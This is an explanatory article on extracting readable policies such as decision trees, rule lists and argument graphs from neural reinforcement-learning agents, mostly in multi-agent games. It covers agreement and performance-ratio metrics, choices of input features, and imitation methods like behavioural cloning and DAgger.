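# Extracting readable policies from agents trained in complex multi-agent games

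## Learned policies, multi-agent games and readable copies

Policy extraction means fitting a small, readable model to the behaviour of a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. In this kind of machine learning, a program (the agent) tries actions in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more. The result is a policy, a rule that gives an action for each thing the agent might observe. In most current work the policy is a neural network with thousands to millions of weights, and nobody can tell from the weights why the agent took a particular action. The readable model that imitates it might be a decision tree (a branching list of tests on input features that ends in an action), a list of rules or a short program.

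Researchers call the network the expert policy and the imitation the extracted policy, or sometimes the student or surrogate. "Expert" means only that somebody wants to copy the policy, and some expert policies play badly.

Most of this work concerns agents that act alone. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) covers more than 250 papers, of which 17 imitate an opaque policy with a decision tree. Only one of those 17 deals with several agents at once. But many proposed uses for trained agents, such as running traffic signals or defending computer networks, involve several agents.

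### Two defenders, two targets

A small game called physical deception is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) trained agents in this and other simple two-dimensional worlds in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*. In the version that Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) use in *MAVIPER*, two defenders guard two targets, only one of which is real, against one intruder. Only the defenders' inputs include which target is real. A game lasts 25 time steps. The defenders succeed if they split up and cover both targets at the same time, and the intruder succeeds if it reaches the real one.

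Rushing to the real target is a poor plan for the defenders because it shows the intruder where to go. Defenders that Lowe and colleagues trained with an older method did roughly this. One went straight to the real target, with the intruder following it, and the other wandered off. Defenders trained with the method the paper introduced learned to take one target each, and they covered both about 94% of the time.

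Formally, this is a Markov game, which has a set of states (where everyone and everything is), a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the next state from the current state and everyone's simultaneous actions, and a reward for each agent. It is called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and actions. Game theorists call the same object a stochastic game, a name that stresses the randomness of the transitions, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out.

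Each agent tries to collect a large return, which is the total of its rewards over the game, usually with later rewards counted a little less:

$$R_i = \sum_{t} \gamma^t \, r_i^t$$

Here $r_i^t$ is agent $i$'s reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the value that Lowe and colleagues used, a reward ten steps away counts about 60% as much as an immediate one.

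A Q-value is the return an agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and follows its policy from then on. For a single agent, it is a function of the state and the action, $Q(s, a)$. With several agents, it also depends on the other agents' actions, $Q_i(s, a_1, \ldots, a_N)$. Suppose both defenders stand midway between the targets. In this same state, moving left has a high Q-value for the first defender if the second moves right, and a low one if the second also moves left.

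Multi-agent games are classified by their rewards. In a cooperative game, all agents share one reward. In a purely adversarial (zero-sum) game, whatever one side gains the other loses. All other games are mixed, or general-sum, including physical deception, where the defenders share a goal and the intruder opposes it. The type of game matters when replacing one policy with another. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, it is safe to mix opponents from different training runs in zero-sum games once each has reached an equilibrium, but not in other games. In physical deception, for example, one well-trained pair of defenders may have settled on "first goes left, second goes right" and another pair on the reverse. If we combine one defender from each pair, both may go left.

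An agent seldom receives the whole state. It receives an observation, some list of features that reflects part of the state, and the game is then partially observable. Poker, StarCraft and Diplomacy are the examples in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025). In such games the past carries information. The intruder, for instance, could learn something about the real target from how the defenders have moved so far. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, warns that a policy which uses only the current observation can be arbitrarily worse than one which uses the history, though in simpler cases it may do well or even be optimal. This matters for extraction because Milani and colleagues, like most others who extract trees, define a tree as a map from the current observation to an action. Such a tree cannot fully copy an expert that relies on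 memory, unless somebody adds a summary of the past to its inputs. (The networks in Lowe and colleagues' experiments had no memory either, so there a tree loses nothing on that score.)

Training several agents together is also difficult because all the policies change at once, so each agent faces an environment that keeps shifting. A move that worked with a partner earlier in training can fail once that partner's policy has changed. Lowe and colleagues addressed this by giving each agent a centralised critic, a Q-value network that takes in the observations and actions of all agents. When everyone's actions are known, the rule for what happens next stays the same even as the policies change. The policy network still receives only its own agent's observation. This arrangement is called centralised training with decentralised execution, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026)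 describes it as the dominant approach for cooperative agents. The critic isn't used during play, but extraction methods can use its Q-values to identify situations where a wrong action would greatly reduce the expected return.

### What extraction produces

The training data come from rollouts, or played-out games, with the expert's action recorded beside each observation. A learning algorithm fits a readable model to these pairs much as it would to any other labelled data. For the first defender, the model might be a tree with two tests. If the left target is more than a short distance to the left, the defender moves left. Otherwise, it moves up if the target is above it and stays where it is if not. A person can easily follow these rules, and because the tree is a complete policy, it can play the game in place of the network.

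The more familiar way to explain a network is to highlight the inputs that influenced it, with a heat map over an image (a saliency map) or a score for each feature. A score might show that the first defender's choice depends strongly on the position of the left target, but not whether the defender is heading there or keeping clear. Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025), in *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, object more generally that such methods pick out aspects of the state without showing how the policy uses them. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, had earlier reviewed how researchers used saliency maps for game-playing agents and found that the resulting explanations were often subjective and unfalsifiable. They recommended using the maps for exploration rather than explanation. An extracted policy can at least be refuted, because it specifies an action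 for every observation and anyone can check whether the network takes that action.

Another option is to skip the network and train a readable policy from scratch. Saulières counts 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that imitate an opaque one, though about a dozen of the 54 did not aim for readability. With direct training, the policy people read is the one that acts, so there can be no mismatch between them. But it is hard to train such a policy to play well. Chen and colleagues report that training trees directly is unstable and leads to weaker performance. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, found that an earlier method of this kind failed even to balance a pole on a moving cart, a beginner's exercise in the field. Training a policy from scratch also doesn't help someone who already has a network and wants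 to know what it does.

### Four reasons to want a copy

People extract policies to explain the expert, replace it, verify its behaviour or teach others how to play. Papers often mention several of these goals together, but the goals call for different tests.

If the copy is meant to explain the expert, it has to make the same choices, including the mistakes, and the number of games it wins doesn't matter. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023) state in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* that when the extracted policy departs from the network's decision, it has failed to interpret that decision.

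The standard changes when a readable copy will replace the network. Milani and colleagues judge their trees by how well the trees play because they mean to deploy them instead of the networks. Chen and colleagues have a similar use in mind, with traffic signals as one example, and point out that when several copies are deployed together, none of them has a competent expert as a partner. A replacement therefore needs to be tested with the partners it will have in deployment.

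Verification means proving that a policy has some property in every situation, including those that never came up in a test game. This is usually very slow or infeasible with a neural network. A tree makes it manageable because it divides the space of situations into regions and gives one action for each. Bastani and colleagues verified a tree for a toy version of Pong, in which a ball bounces around a box 30 units wide and 20 high and a paddle at the bottom has to meet it. They only had to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the box always returns there within 40 steps, because repeating the argument then shows that the tree never loses. They wrote the claim as a long formula of linear inequalities, which a standard solver can prove or refute. The solver found a counterexample, a start from which the tree missed the ball, and they removed it by slightly lengthening the paddle,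 which changed the game rather than the tree. The measure of success here is the proof, which covers only the tree, so the network might still lose from some position, however closely the tree agrees with it.

Teaching is the purpose with the least evidence behind it. Kazhdan, Shams and Liò (2020) come near it in *MARLeME*, using a simulated football exercise in which three "takers" try to win the ball from four "keepers". They extracted a model of each taker that ranks simple rules of thumb by importance. All three models ranked "tackle the ball-holder if you are closest" first, but the second taker's next rules were about marking the third keeper, and the third taker's were about marking the fourth. From this they derived a possible strategy, in which one taker tackles and the other two spread out to cut off passes. They did not test whether human players would improve after reading it.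 Measuring agreement and return would not show this either, because a tree with a thousand branches may do well on both and still be too large to learn from.

### Agreement and performance ratio

Agreement is the share of situations in which the extracted policy picks the expert's action. Kazhdan and colleagues call it fidelity, Liu and colleagues consistency. With $\pi_i^*$ for the expert policy of agent $i$ and $\hat\pi_i$ for its copy,

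$$\text{agreement}_i = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim d}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\hat\pi_i(o) = \pi_i^*(o)\}\big]$$

The term in brackets is 1 when the two actions match and 0 when they differ, and the formula averages it over observations $o$ drawn from some collection $d$. The result depends on the choice of $d$. If the observations come from games the expert played, the average measures how well the copy matches the expert in positions the expert reaches. If they come from games the copy played, the average also covers unusual positions the copy reached through its own mistakes, and it may well be lower.

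For performance, Milani and colleagues divide a team's score with copies by its score with experts. Write $U_Z$ for the score of team $Z$. The individual performance ratio replaces a single agent $i$, and the joint ratio replaces the whole team:

$$\text{individual}_i = \frac{U_Z(\hat\pi_i,\, \pi^*_{-i})}{U_Z(\pi^*)} \qquad\qquad \text{joint}_Z = \frac{U_Z(\hat\pi_Z,\, \pi^*_{-Z})}{U_Z(\pi^*)}$$

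The subscript $-i$ stands for every agent except $i$, and $-Z$ for every agent outside the team. These agents keep their expert policies. Here is an invented example for the two defenders over 100 games.

| Defenders in play | Games with both targets covered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1, expert 2 | 80 | 1 |
| Copy 1, expert 2 | 72 | 0.90 (individual) |
| Expert 1, copy 2 | 76 | 0.95 (individual) |
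| Copy 1, copy 2 | 48 | 0.60 (joint) |

Suppose also that each copy picks its expert's action in 2,250 of the 2,500 decisions in those games, an agreement of 0.90. The 0.60 can't be predicted from the 0.90s. An expert partner can make up for a copy that goes to the wrong target by taking the other one. Two copies playing together can both go to the same target and leave the other uncovered.

When a lower score is better, as with time taken or distance from a target, the ratio should be the original's score divided by the copy's. Kazhdan and colleagues' takers needed 9.55 seconds on average to end an episode and their copies needed 10.71, giving a joint ratio of about 0.89. Agreement between the three takers and their copies was 0.86, 0.68 and 0.84.

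A copy can agree with the expert on most steps and still perform badly. Bastani and colleagues constructed a game of $T$ steps in which one candidate copy departs from the expert on a share of steps that shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, yet earns no reward because it errs at the one critical step. Another candidate departs from the expert on a constant share of steps and earns almost the full reward. Liu and colleagues compared several copies of one expert on a StarCraft II map with eight marines a side. A tree from a standard method agreed with the expert 76.5% of the time and won 0.7% of its battles. A support vector machine, a kind of classifier that is harder to read than a small tree, agreed 76.9% of the time and won 78.8% of its battles.

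Liu and colleagues argue that extraction methods optimise for reward and neglect agreement with the original policy. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) makes nearly the opposite criticism, that most methods only minimise the distance between the two policies' behaviours and ignore how much each action is worth. These criticisms mostly don't conflict, because they apply to different purposes. The first is fair when the goal is to explain the original policy, and the second when the goal is to replace it.

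A performance ratio can also exceed 1, since it compares the copy's score with the expert's, not their choices. The expert is rarely optimal, and a simpler policy may happen to leave out some of its mistakes. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, fitted roughly 40,000 small policies to trained networks and found that a more readable policy sometimes earned more reward. Chance or the choice of performance measure can also push the ratio above 1. If the two copied defenders covered both targets in 84 games out of 100 and the experts did so in 80, the ratio would be 1.05, but chance typically shifts each count by about four games. On a simple driving task called Mountain Car, Kazhdan and colleagues measured performance by how long an episode took to run on their laptop. The copy finished about 18 times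 faster, largely because it took less time to compute each action.

A copy that reliably outscores the expert is welcome as a replacement but flawed as an explanation, because it must be acting differently somewhere. An engineer who wants to know why the expert fails in 20 games out of 100 may search the copy for a flaw it doesn't have. Even a score ratio of exactly 1 does not prove that the copy and the expert act alike. If the experts always send the first defender left and the second right, and the copies do the opposite, both teams may cover the targets equally often even though the copies hardly ever choose the expert's action.

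## Choosing the readable form and its inputs

Before fitting a copy, a researcher has to choose the kind of model and its inputs. Kohler and colleagues, following the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton, separate two tasks that people tend to conflate when they call a policy "readable". One is working out by hand which action the policy takes in a given situation, and the other is reading the whole policy to get an idea of how it plays. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) adds that a reader must also understand the parts, so a short model with obscure inputs can still be hard to understand.

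### Trees with one feature per test

The usual choice is a decision tree in which every test compares one input with one number. Milani and colleagues allow at most six tests between the top of the tree and an action. One of their trees, for a game in which three agents must spread out over three landmarks, has two levels of tests and reproduces the expert's behaviour of heading for one of the landmarks. A reader can trace any decision down such a tree and see which input would have had to differ to change the action. An engineer can replace a bad action at the end of a branch by hand without changing the other branches.

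The amount to read depends on the tree's depth $d$, the largest number of tests on any path. Working out one action takes at most $d$ tests, but the whole tree can have up to $2^d - 1$ tests and $2^d$ leaves, the endpoints that hold the actions. A team needs one tree per agent, unless its members share a policy.

| Depth | Tests for one action | Tests in one tree | Leaves in one tree | Tests, two agents | Tests, eight agents |
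|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 15 | 16 | 30 | 120 |
| 6 | 6 | 63 | 64 | 126 | 504 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 | 1,024 | 2,046 | 8,184 |

These are upper limits, since a fitted tree often has some short branches. Few readers could understand the overall strategy from the 1,023 tests in a full tree of depth 10, even though they could trace any single decision in ten steps.

Reading a team's trees takes more work than the totals suggest. To find out whether two defenders ever go to the same target, a reader has to consider pairs of leaves, and two trees with 16 leaves each have 256 pairs. Three trees of depth 6, with 64 leaves each, have 262,144 triples. Many of these combinations can never occur, because all the agents are in the same game at the same moment, but it is hard to tell which by eye.

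Kohler and colleagues tried to measure both kinds of effort without human readers. They rewrote each policy as a plain Python program with every multiplication and comparison written out, timed the computation of one action, and counted the bytes in the program. Trees ran faster than small neural networks, but a small network could take fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The form that best balanced readability and reward also varied by task. It was a small network on Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task, and a tree on Pong. Bytes and milliseconds are only stand-ins for a reader's effort, because a network of a few units makes a short program whose weights may still mean nothing to anyone.

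### Weighted sums and soft trees

Single-feature tests are bad at comparing one input with another. Suppose a defender and a target each stand on one of ten squares in a row. The defender should move left whenever the target is to its left. If the inputs are the two square numbers, a tree needs 18 tests to get all 100 combinations right, because it has to work along the row square by square. A weighted sum needs only one test, which checks whether the defender's number minus the target's is positive.

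Researchers call trees with such tests oblique. Each test has the form

$$w_1 o_1 + w_2 o_2 + \dots + w_n o_n \le c$$

where $o_1, \dots, o_n$ are the inputs, $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are weights and $c$ is a threshold. The subtraction above is easy to read because it has two terms in the same unit. A fitted test may well have a weight for every input, and a sum of a position, a velocity and twenty other things has no name. Kohler and colleagues cite user studies in which people found ordinary trees easier to understand than models with equations in them. Milani and colleagues considered a single-agent method that mixes several trees with slanted boundaries of this kind, and decided that the gain in performance was too small to justify the extra complexity.

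A linear policy has no tree. It computes a score for each action as a weighted sum of the inputs and takes the action with the highest score. Kohler and colleagues print one for Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley. It has three scores, each a weighted sum of the car's position and velocity plus a constant, so the policy has at most nine numbers. A reader can see the main idea in the weights, since the score for pushing left rises steeply as the car rolls left. With two inputs this is perhaps the most readable form, but every added input adds a weight to every score.

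In a soft tree, each test sends a situation partly down both branches. The share that goes right is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1 o_1 + \dots + w_n o_n + b)}}$$

with $b$ a constant. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the weight of the leaf at its end, and the policy averages the action probabilities of all leaves using these weights. The attraction is that the smooth formula lets researchers train the tree by the same gradient methods as a neural network, and MIXRTs, a method for StarCraft II battles, uses soft trees. But no single path accounts for the action any more. With 22 inputs, a soft tree of depth 4 has 15 × 22 = 330 weights, and all of them bear on every decision. A reader can follow just the likeliest branch at each test, at the price of reading an approximation of the copy. Liu and colleagues suggest soft trees for harder games and concede that they may cost some interpretability.

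### Rules and ranked arguments

A rule list is a series of if-then statements in which the first one that matches applies. Any tree converts into one, but a tree with 16 leaves becomes 16 rules with up to four conditions each, so converting it doesn't give the reader less to read. A few rules can, however, describe part of a policy and leave out the rest, which is why *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) uses RIPPER, a standard rule-learning algorithm. A partial copy can't play the game by itself, and its agreement with the expert means little unless the reader also knows what share of situations the rules cover. Readers also can't understand a later rule in isolation, because the fifth rule, for example, applies only where the first four do not.

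Rules written in logic can contain variables, which helps in games with many similar units. For example, the single rule "If you are the taker closest to a keeper, mark that keeper" covers three takers and four keepers, which would take twelve rules without variables. Someone must first define "closest" and "mark", however. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that logical rules let users connect a policy to their domain knowledge, but object that such rules require extensive feature engineering.

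Kazhdan and colleagues used MARLeME to extract ranked rules of thumb that form an argument graph, which is similar to a rule list. Each rule is an argument, and two arguments conflict if they assign different actions to the same agent or the same action to different agents. In each situation, the program collects the arguments whose conditions hold and links every conflicting pair. The higher-ranked argument in each pair defeats the lower, and the agent takes the action that the surviving arguments assign to it.

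Suppose takers 1 and 2 both have an argument for marking keeper 3, and taker 2's ranks higher. Taker 2's argument defeats taker 1's. But if taker 2 also has an even higher-ranked argument for tackling the ball-holder, that one defeats taker 2's marking argument, and taker 1's is reinstated. A reader can therefore see how teammates' options affected a single agent's decision, which separate trees for each agent don't show.

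The user supplies the arguments and the definition of a conflict, and the algorithm learns only the ranking of the arguments from data. For every recorded situation, it compares the arguments that applied. Each argument that recommended the action the agent took scores a point against each one that recommended something else. The algorithm then discards comparisons with few points, which removes circular preferences, and sorts the arguments. Where the data don't determine the order, it uses a default order from the user.

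For the football exercise, Kazhdan and colleagues took five types of argument from earlier work on the same game. One type is about tackling and four are about marking a particular keeper, which makes 17 arguments per taker and 51 for the team. Anyone who knows football can read them, but the copy can never choose an action that no argument recommends. Kazhdan and colleagues suggest that a larger set might improve the copy of the second taker, the least faithful of the three.

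They also tried working without expert knowledge of the kind used for football. For Mountain Car, they divided position and velocity into 20 ranges each and wrote one argument for every combination of ranges and each of the three actions, 1,200 in all. The copy agreed with the original in 93% of cases, but 1,200 arguments are too many to read, so they inspected the policy by plotting it instead. Adding a third input, also divided into 20 ranges, would raise the number of arguments to 24,000.

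The three takers had also learned without neural networks, using an older method that stores values for overlapping patches of the input space. The Mountain Car agent was a deep network, but it acted alone. So MARLeME's results don't show how well a few dozen hand-written arguments can imitate a team of deep networks.

### Nearest neighbours and support vector machines

Liu and colleagues count two further forms as "self-explainable". With their own extraction method on the StarCraft II map with eight marines a side, they compared both with a tree:

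| Form of the copy | Battles won | Agreement with the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 24.0% | 79.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 64.3% | 77.4% |
| Support vector machine | 78.8% | 76.9% |

The two alternatives won far more often than the tree, although they agreed with the expert slightly less. On a smaller map with three marines a side, the nearest-neighbour copy beat the tree on both wins and agreement. This is good evidence that the tree form was limiting how well the copy played. The results don't show that anyone can read the alternatives, and Liu and colleagues print no explanation obtained from either.

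A nearest-neighbour copy keeps its training data. In a new situation, it finds the $k$ most similar stored situations and takes the action stored with most of them. This is arguably self-explaining because a reader can look up those $k$ situations, much as people justify a decision by pointing to similar past cases. *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts* (2020) explores a similar policy structure, partly because a linear policy may be too limited.

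In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025) call the usual view "overly simplistic" because, when each stored case has hundreds of features, looking at the neighbours does not show which features mattered. In one of their examples, a model classifies a handwritten digit as a 4, but changing 13 of its 784 pixels changes the answer to a 9. A reader could not identify those 13 pixels by comparing the image with its nearest neighbour. Barceló and colleagues also prove that finding the smallest set of features that guarantees an answer is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Their solvers still produced explanations for data with hundreds of features and thousands of points in under two minutes. These explanations help with single decisions, but a reader who wants to understand the whole policy has only the data to read, and Liu and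 colleagues collected up to 30,000 recorded steps when they measured agreement.

A support vector machine separates two actions with a score

$$f(o) = \sum_{j} \alpha_j K(x_j, o) + b$$

where the $x_j$ are selected training situations (the support vectors), $K$ measures how similar each one is to the current observation $o$, the $\alpha_j$ are positive or negative weights, and $b$ is a constant. The sign of the score decides, and a game with more than two actions needs several such scores. With the simplest choice of $K$, the formula collapses into a single weighted sum of the inputs, as readable as any linear policy. Otherwise a reader has to add up similarities to what may be hundreds of situations.

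The general literature on explanation contradicts Liu and colleagues here. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* groups support vector machines with neural networks, as models that fail all of its tests of transparency and need a separate explanation. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) reviews techniques for extracting rules from support vector machines. Someone who copies a network into a support vector machine may therefore have to extract rules from the copy as well. Nearest neighbours have a better claim to being readable, as long as the inputs are few and familiar.

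The table below sets the forms side by side for an agent with 22 inputs. The trees have depth 4.

| Form | To work out one action | To read the whole policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree | Up to 4 comparisons | 15 comparisons, 16 actions |
| Oblique tree | Up to 4 sums of 22 terms | 15 sums, 16 actions |
| Soft tree | 15 sums and an average over 16 leaves | 330 weights, 16 sets of probabilities |
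| Rule list from the ordinary tree | Up to 16 rules, in order | 16 rules of up to 4 conditions |
| Argument graph | Find the arguments that apply and settle conflicts by rank | All arguments and their ranking |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to every stored situation | Every stored situation |
| Support vector machine | Similarity to every support vector | All support vectors and weights |

### Inputs a reader can recognise

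Another solution to the ten-square problem is to give an ordinary tree the difference between the two positions as an input, so that it needs only one test. The subtraction is then done before the tree is applied, and the result can have a name such as "distance to target". Small trees often depend on this kind of preparation.

Kohler and colleagues fitted a model to predict from a task's properties how readable a good policy for it would be. The number of inputs was the most informative property, accounting for about 81% of the total importance for the time measure and 36% for the size measure. Their Atari policies received the positions of on-screen objects instead of pixels, as 20 numbers for Pong and 180 for Seaquest, a submarine game. Some fairly compact policies solved Pong, but none solved Seaquest.

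Raw pixels would make even a very short tree unreadable, because its tests would be like "is the pixel in row 40, column 62 brighter than 0.3?", which describes no event in the game. The inputs in StarCraft II are better because each has a name, such as a unit's own health, the distance to each enemy or each enemy's health. But the list grows with the number of units, and players don't think in terms of "distance to enemy 5". To express "attack the weakest enemy in range", a tree has to compare the enemies' health values with one another, which single-feature tests do badly. Replacing those values with one input, "health of the weakest enemy in range", would fix that, but it would also discard that enemy's position and the other enemies' health, so the copy could no longer imitate an expert that uses this information.

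Milani and colleagues' predator-prey game is a good example of such a trade. Two predators chase two faster prey around two obstacles, and each agent receives 22 or 24 numbers, depending on its team. Four of these are the agent's own position and velocity, and nearly all the rest are signs. Some signs show whether an obstacle or another agent is to the left or right and above or below. Others show which way some of these objects are moving relative to the agent, or give the left-right and up-down order of the two agents on each team.

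A test on a sign translates directly into English, for instance "is prey 1 to my right?", with no threshold to interpret. However, signs omit distance, so a prey just out of reach and a prey at the far end of the field produce the same signs. The order of the two prey sometimes shows which is horizontally nearer: if both are to the predator's right and prey 1 is to the right of prey 2, then prey 2 is nearer. If one is on the left and the other on the right, the signs do not determine which is closer.

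Even this list of 22 inputs is long for a small tree. A tree of depth 4 has at most 15 tests, so it has to ignore at least seven of the inputs, and any one decision uses at most four. Milani and colleagues say the number of inputs makes it hard to capture the right behaviour in this game with a small tree.

They describe the signs as a change to the game's observations, which suggests that the expert networks learned from the same reduced inputs as the trees. If so, the performance ratio for this game compares experts and trees with the same inputs, but leaves out any performance the experts lost by not receiving distances. They also mention that the trees could have simpler inputs than the experts, in which case the ratio would include that loss.

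Researchers can leave part of the input selection to an algorithm. In *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020) used a traffic simulator in which eleven vehicles share one policy. They supplied eight basic operations, such as finding the next junction ahead, finding the next vehicle behind a given point, and measuring the separation between two positions. Chaining these produced 308 candidate inputs, each of which can be understood from the operations used to build it. For example, "separation between my position and the next junction" takes three operations. The tree-fitting algorithm then selected which candidates to use.

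The researchers copied hand-written policies, which let them check their results against a known answer, an unusual advantage. One policy was itself a tree with 39 leaves and six inputs. Trees that had to choose from all 308 candidate inputs came within 0.25 percentage points of the accuracy of a tree given only the correct six, except after heavy pruning. The researchers also tried a set of inputs that someone who didn't know the policy might think sensible. It included the distance, angle, speed and heading of nearby vehicles, but nothing about junctions. The resulting tree was less accurate and failed badly when it drove the vehicles itself.

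The comparison slightly favors the method, because Bewley and colleagues picked eight operations that could generate the six correct inputs. Nobody knows in advance which quantities a trained network's decisions depend on. If the tree copies the network poorly, the tree may be too small or a needed input may be missing, and a low agreement score does not show which.

### Inputs that a network supplies

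If nobody can write down good inputs, a neural network can compute some. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) did this in *ReShap* for two Atari games, Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner, using a convolutional network that condenses four stacked frames of 84 × 84 pixels into 16 numbers. They recorded these numbers and the chosen action at every step of 1,000 episodes for each expert, then fitted a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression to the records. They skipped the condensing step for Lunar Lander, which already has eight physical inputs such as height, speed and angle. The experts were trained with three common algorithms, PPO, DQN and A2C. Only one agent learns and acts in each of the three environments, so the experiments include no teammates or trained opponents.

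ReShap also computes Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among the inputs. Let $v(C)$ be the policy's expected output when only the inputs in the set $C$ are known. The Shapley value of input $i$ among $n$ inputs is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all inputs. This is the average change in the output when input $i$ becomes known, over all orders in which the inputs could become known. Take an invented policy with two inputs that attacks with probability 0.5 if neither is known, 0.7 if only distance is, 0.6 if only health is, and 0.9 if both are. Learning the distance adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. Health gets 0.15. Together they account for the full rise from 0.5 to 0.9. In ReShap these values accompany the copies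 as commentary and play no part in fitting them.

The copies' returns, as percentages of the expert's, were as follows.

| Environment and expert | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
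| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |
| Lunar Lander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |

The A2C experts for the two Atari games took the same action at every step, so copying them was trivial. Linear regression did badly because it treats the action's number as a quantity. It might compute 6.76 and round to action 7, even though the numbers are only labels. Logistic regression avoids this by computing a separate score for each action. In the DQN rows for Lunar Lander, the tree again agreed with the expert more often than logistic regression did (78% of steps against 73%) but earned far less reward.

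The Atari trees look strong, but they probably don't explain anything. In the worked example for Ms. Pac-Man, the reader checks whether F13 is at most 0.81, F7 at most 1.97, and F11 at most 20.08, and arrives at action 7. Nobody knows what F13 represents. It might relate to a ghost, the remaining pellets, or some unnamed mixture. Qian and colleagues had a language model turn the path into prose, and the resulting explanation was that the agent took action 7 because F13 exceeded its threshold while F7 and F11 fell below theirs. A Shapley value for F13 has the same defect, since it measures the influence of an unknown quantity.

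The copy also keeps the convolutional network that turns the screen into F1 to F16, so part of it remains opaque. The printed trees show only three levels, while the returns in the table are for the full trees, which may be much larger.

Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the 16 features lack explicit meaning, and they plan to use models that handle both images and language to find meaningful ones. Their Lunar Lander trees are much easier to interpret because they use features with clear meanings. The first test in the PPO expert's tree is whether the vertical velocity is at most −0.05, and vertical velocity also has the largest Shapley values for all three experts. This makes sense because a lander that is falling too fast has to fire its main engine.

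## Copying a single agent

The chosen form and inputs limit what a copy can express. The standard methods for fitting a copy come from work on agents that act alone. Fitting a copy differs from fitting a model to other labelled data because the copy's actions affect which observations it receives next.

### Plain imitation

The simplest method is behavioural cloning, or plain imitation, which fits a decision tree to records of the expert's own games. The usual algorithm, CART, finds the single test that best separates the actions in the data, then repeats the search within each branch until it reaches the depth limit. It then gives each leaf the expert's most common action in the situations that reach it.

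Even a copy that agrees with the expert on 99% of the recorded steps eventually makes a mistake, which can lead to a situation the expert never reaches. The data contain no example of what to do there, so the copy will probably make more mistakes.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives two video-game examples of a copied policy failing in situations that the expert's data did not cover. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, the policy learned to steer from a person's laps on a track that floats in space. Recording more laps did not reduce the number of falls, because most of the laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The copy often got stuck right against an obstacle,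 a position that never came up in the expert's games.

The possible damage from copying errors grows with the square of the game's length. Suppose each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, a game lasts $T$ steps, and the copy errs on a share $\epsilon$ of the steps in the expert's games. Then the copy's total penalty can exceed the expert's by up to $T^2\epsilon$. Roughly, the first error can come at any of $T$ steps, with probability $\epsilon$ each time, and can spoil up to $T$ steps after it. In a game of 100 steps, an error rate of 0.1% could raise the total penalty by as much as 10.

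Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that this worst case is partly due to how the copy is fitted. For an expert that always takes the same action in the same situation, plain imitation can keep the loss proportional to $T$ if two conditions hold. The fitting has to penalise the copy for giving the expert's action a low probability, and the candidate policies have to include the expert itself. The result gives little reassurance about small trees, which almost never meet the second condition because 15 tests can't reproduce a neural network exactly.

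### DAgger

DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") is Ross and colleagues' remedy. It collects the missing examples by letting the copy play:

1. Let the expert play, and record its observations and actions.
2. Fit a copy to the records.
3. Let the copy play, and record the situations it reaches.
4. Look up the action the expert would take in each of those situations, and use it as the label.
5. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones, fit a new copy, and go back to step 3.

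After a set number of rounds, the engineer tests the copies and keeps the best one.

When a copy of the Mario expert gets stuck against an obstacle, the next round's data include the expert's action in that position. In the racing game, the copy almost never fell off the track after five rounds of training, and it never did after 15. In Mario, the copy travelled about 3,000 units per stage, out of roughly 4,200 to 4,300. Both copies were linear policies, not trees, and the Mario copy had 27,152 inputs, so these results show that the training method works but not that it produces readable policies.

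Step 4 is tedious for a human expert, who has to say what they would have done in situations that someone else got into. A neural network can label thousands of situations in seconds, so DAgger is a natural choice for policy extraction. However, DAgger requires access to the network and a game in which the copy can play.

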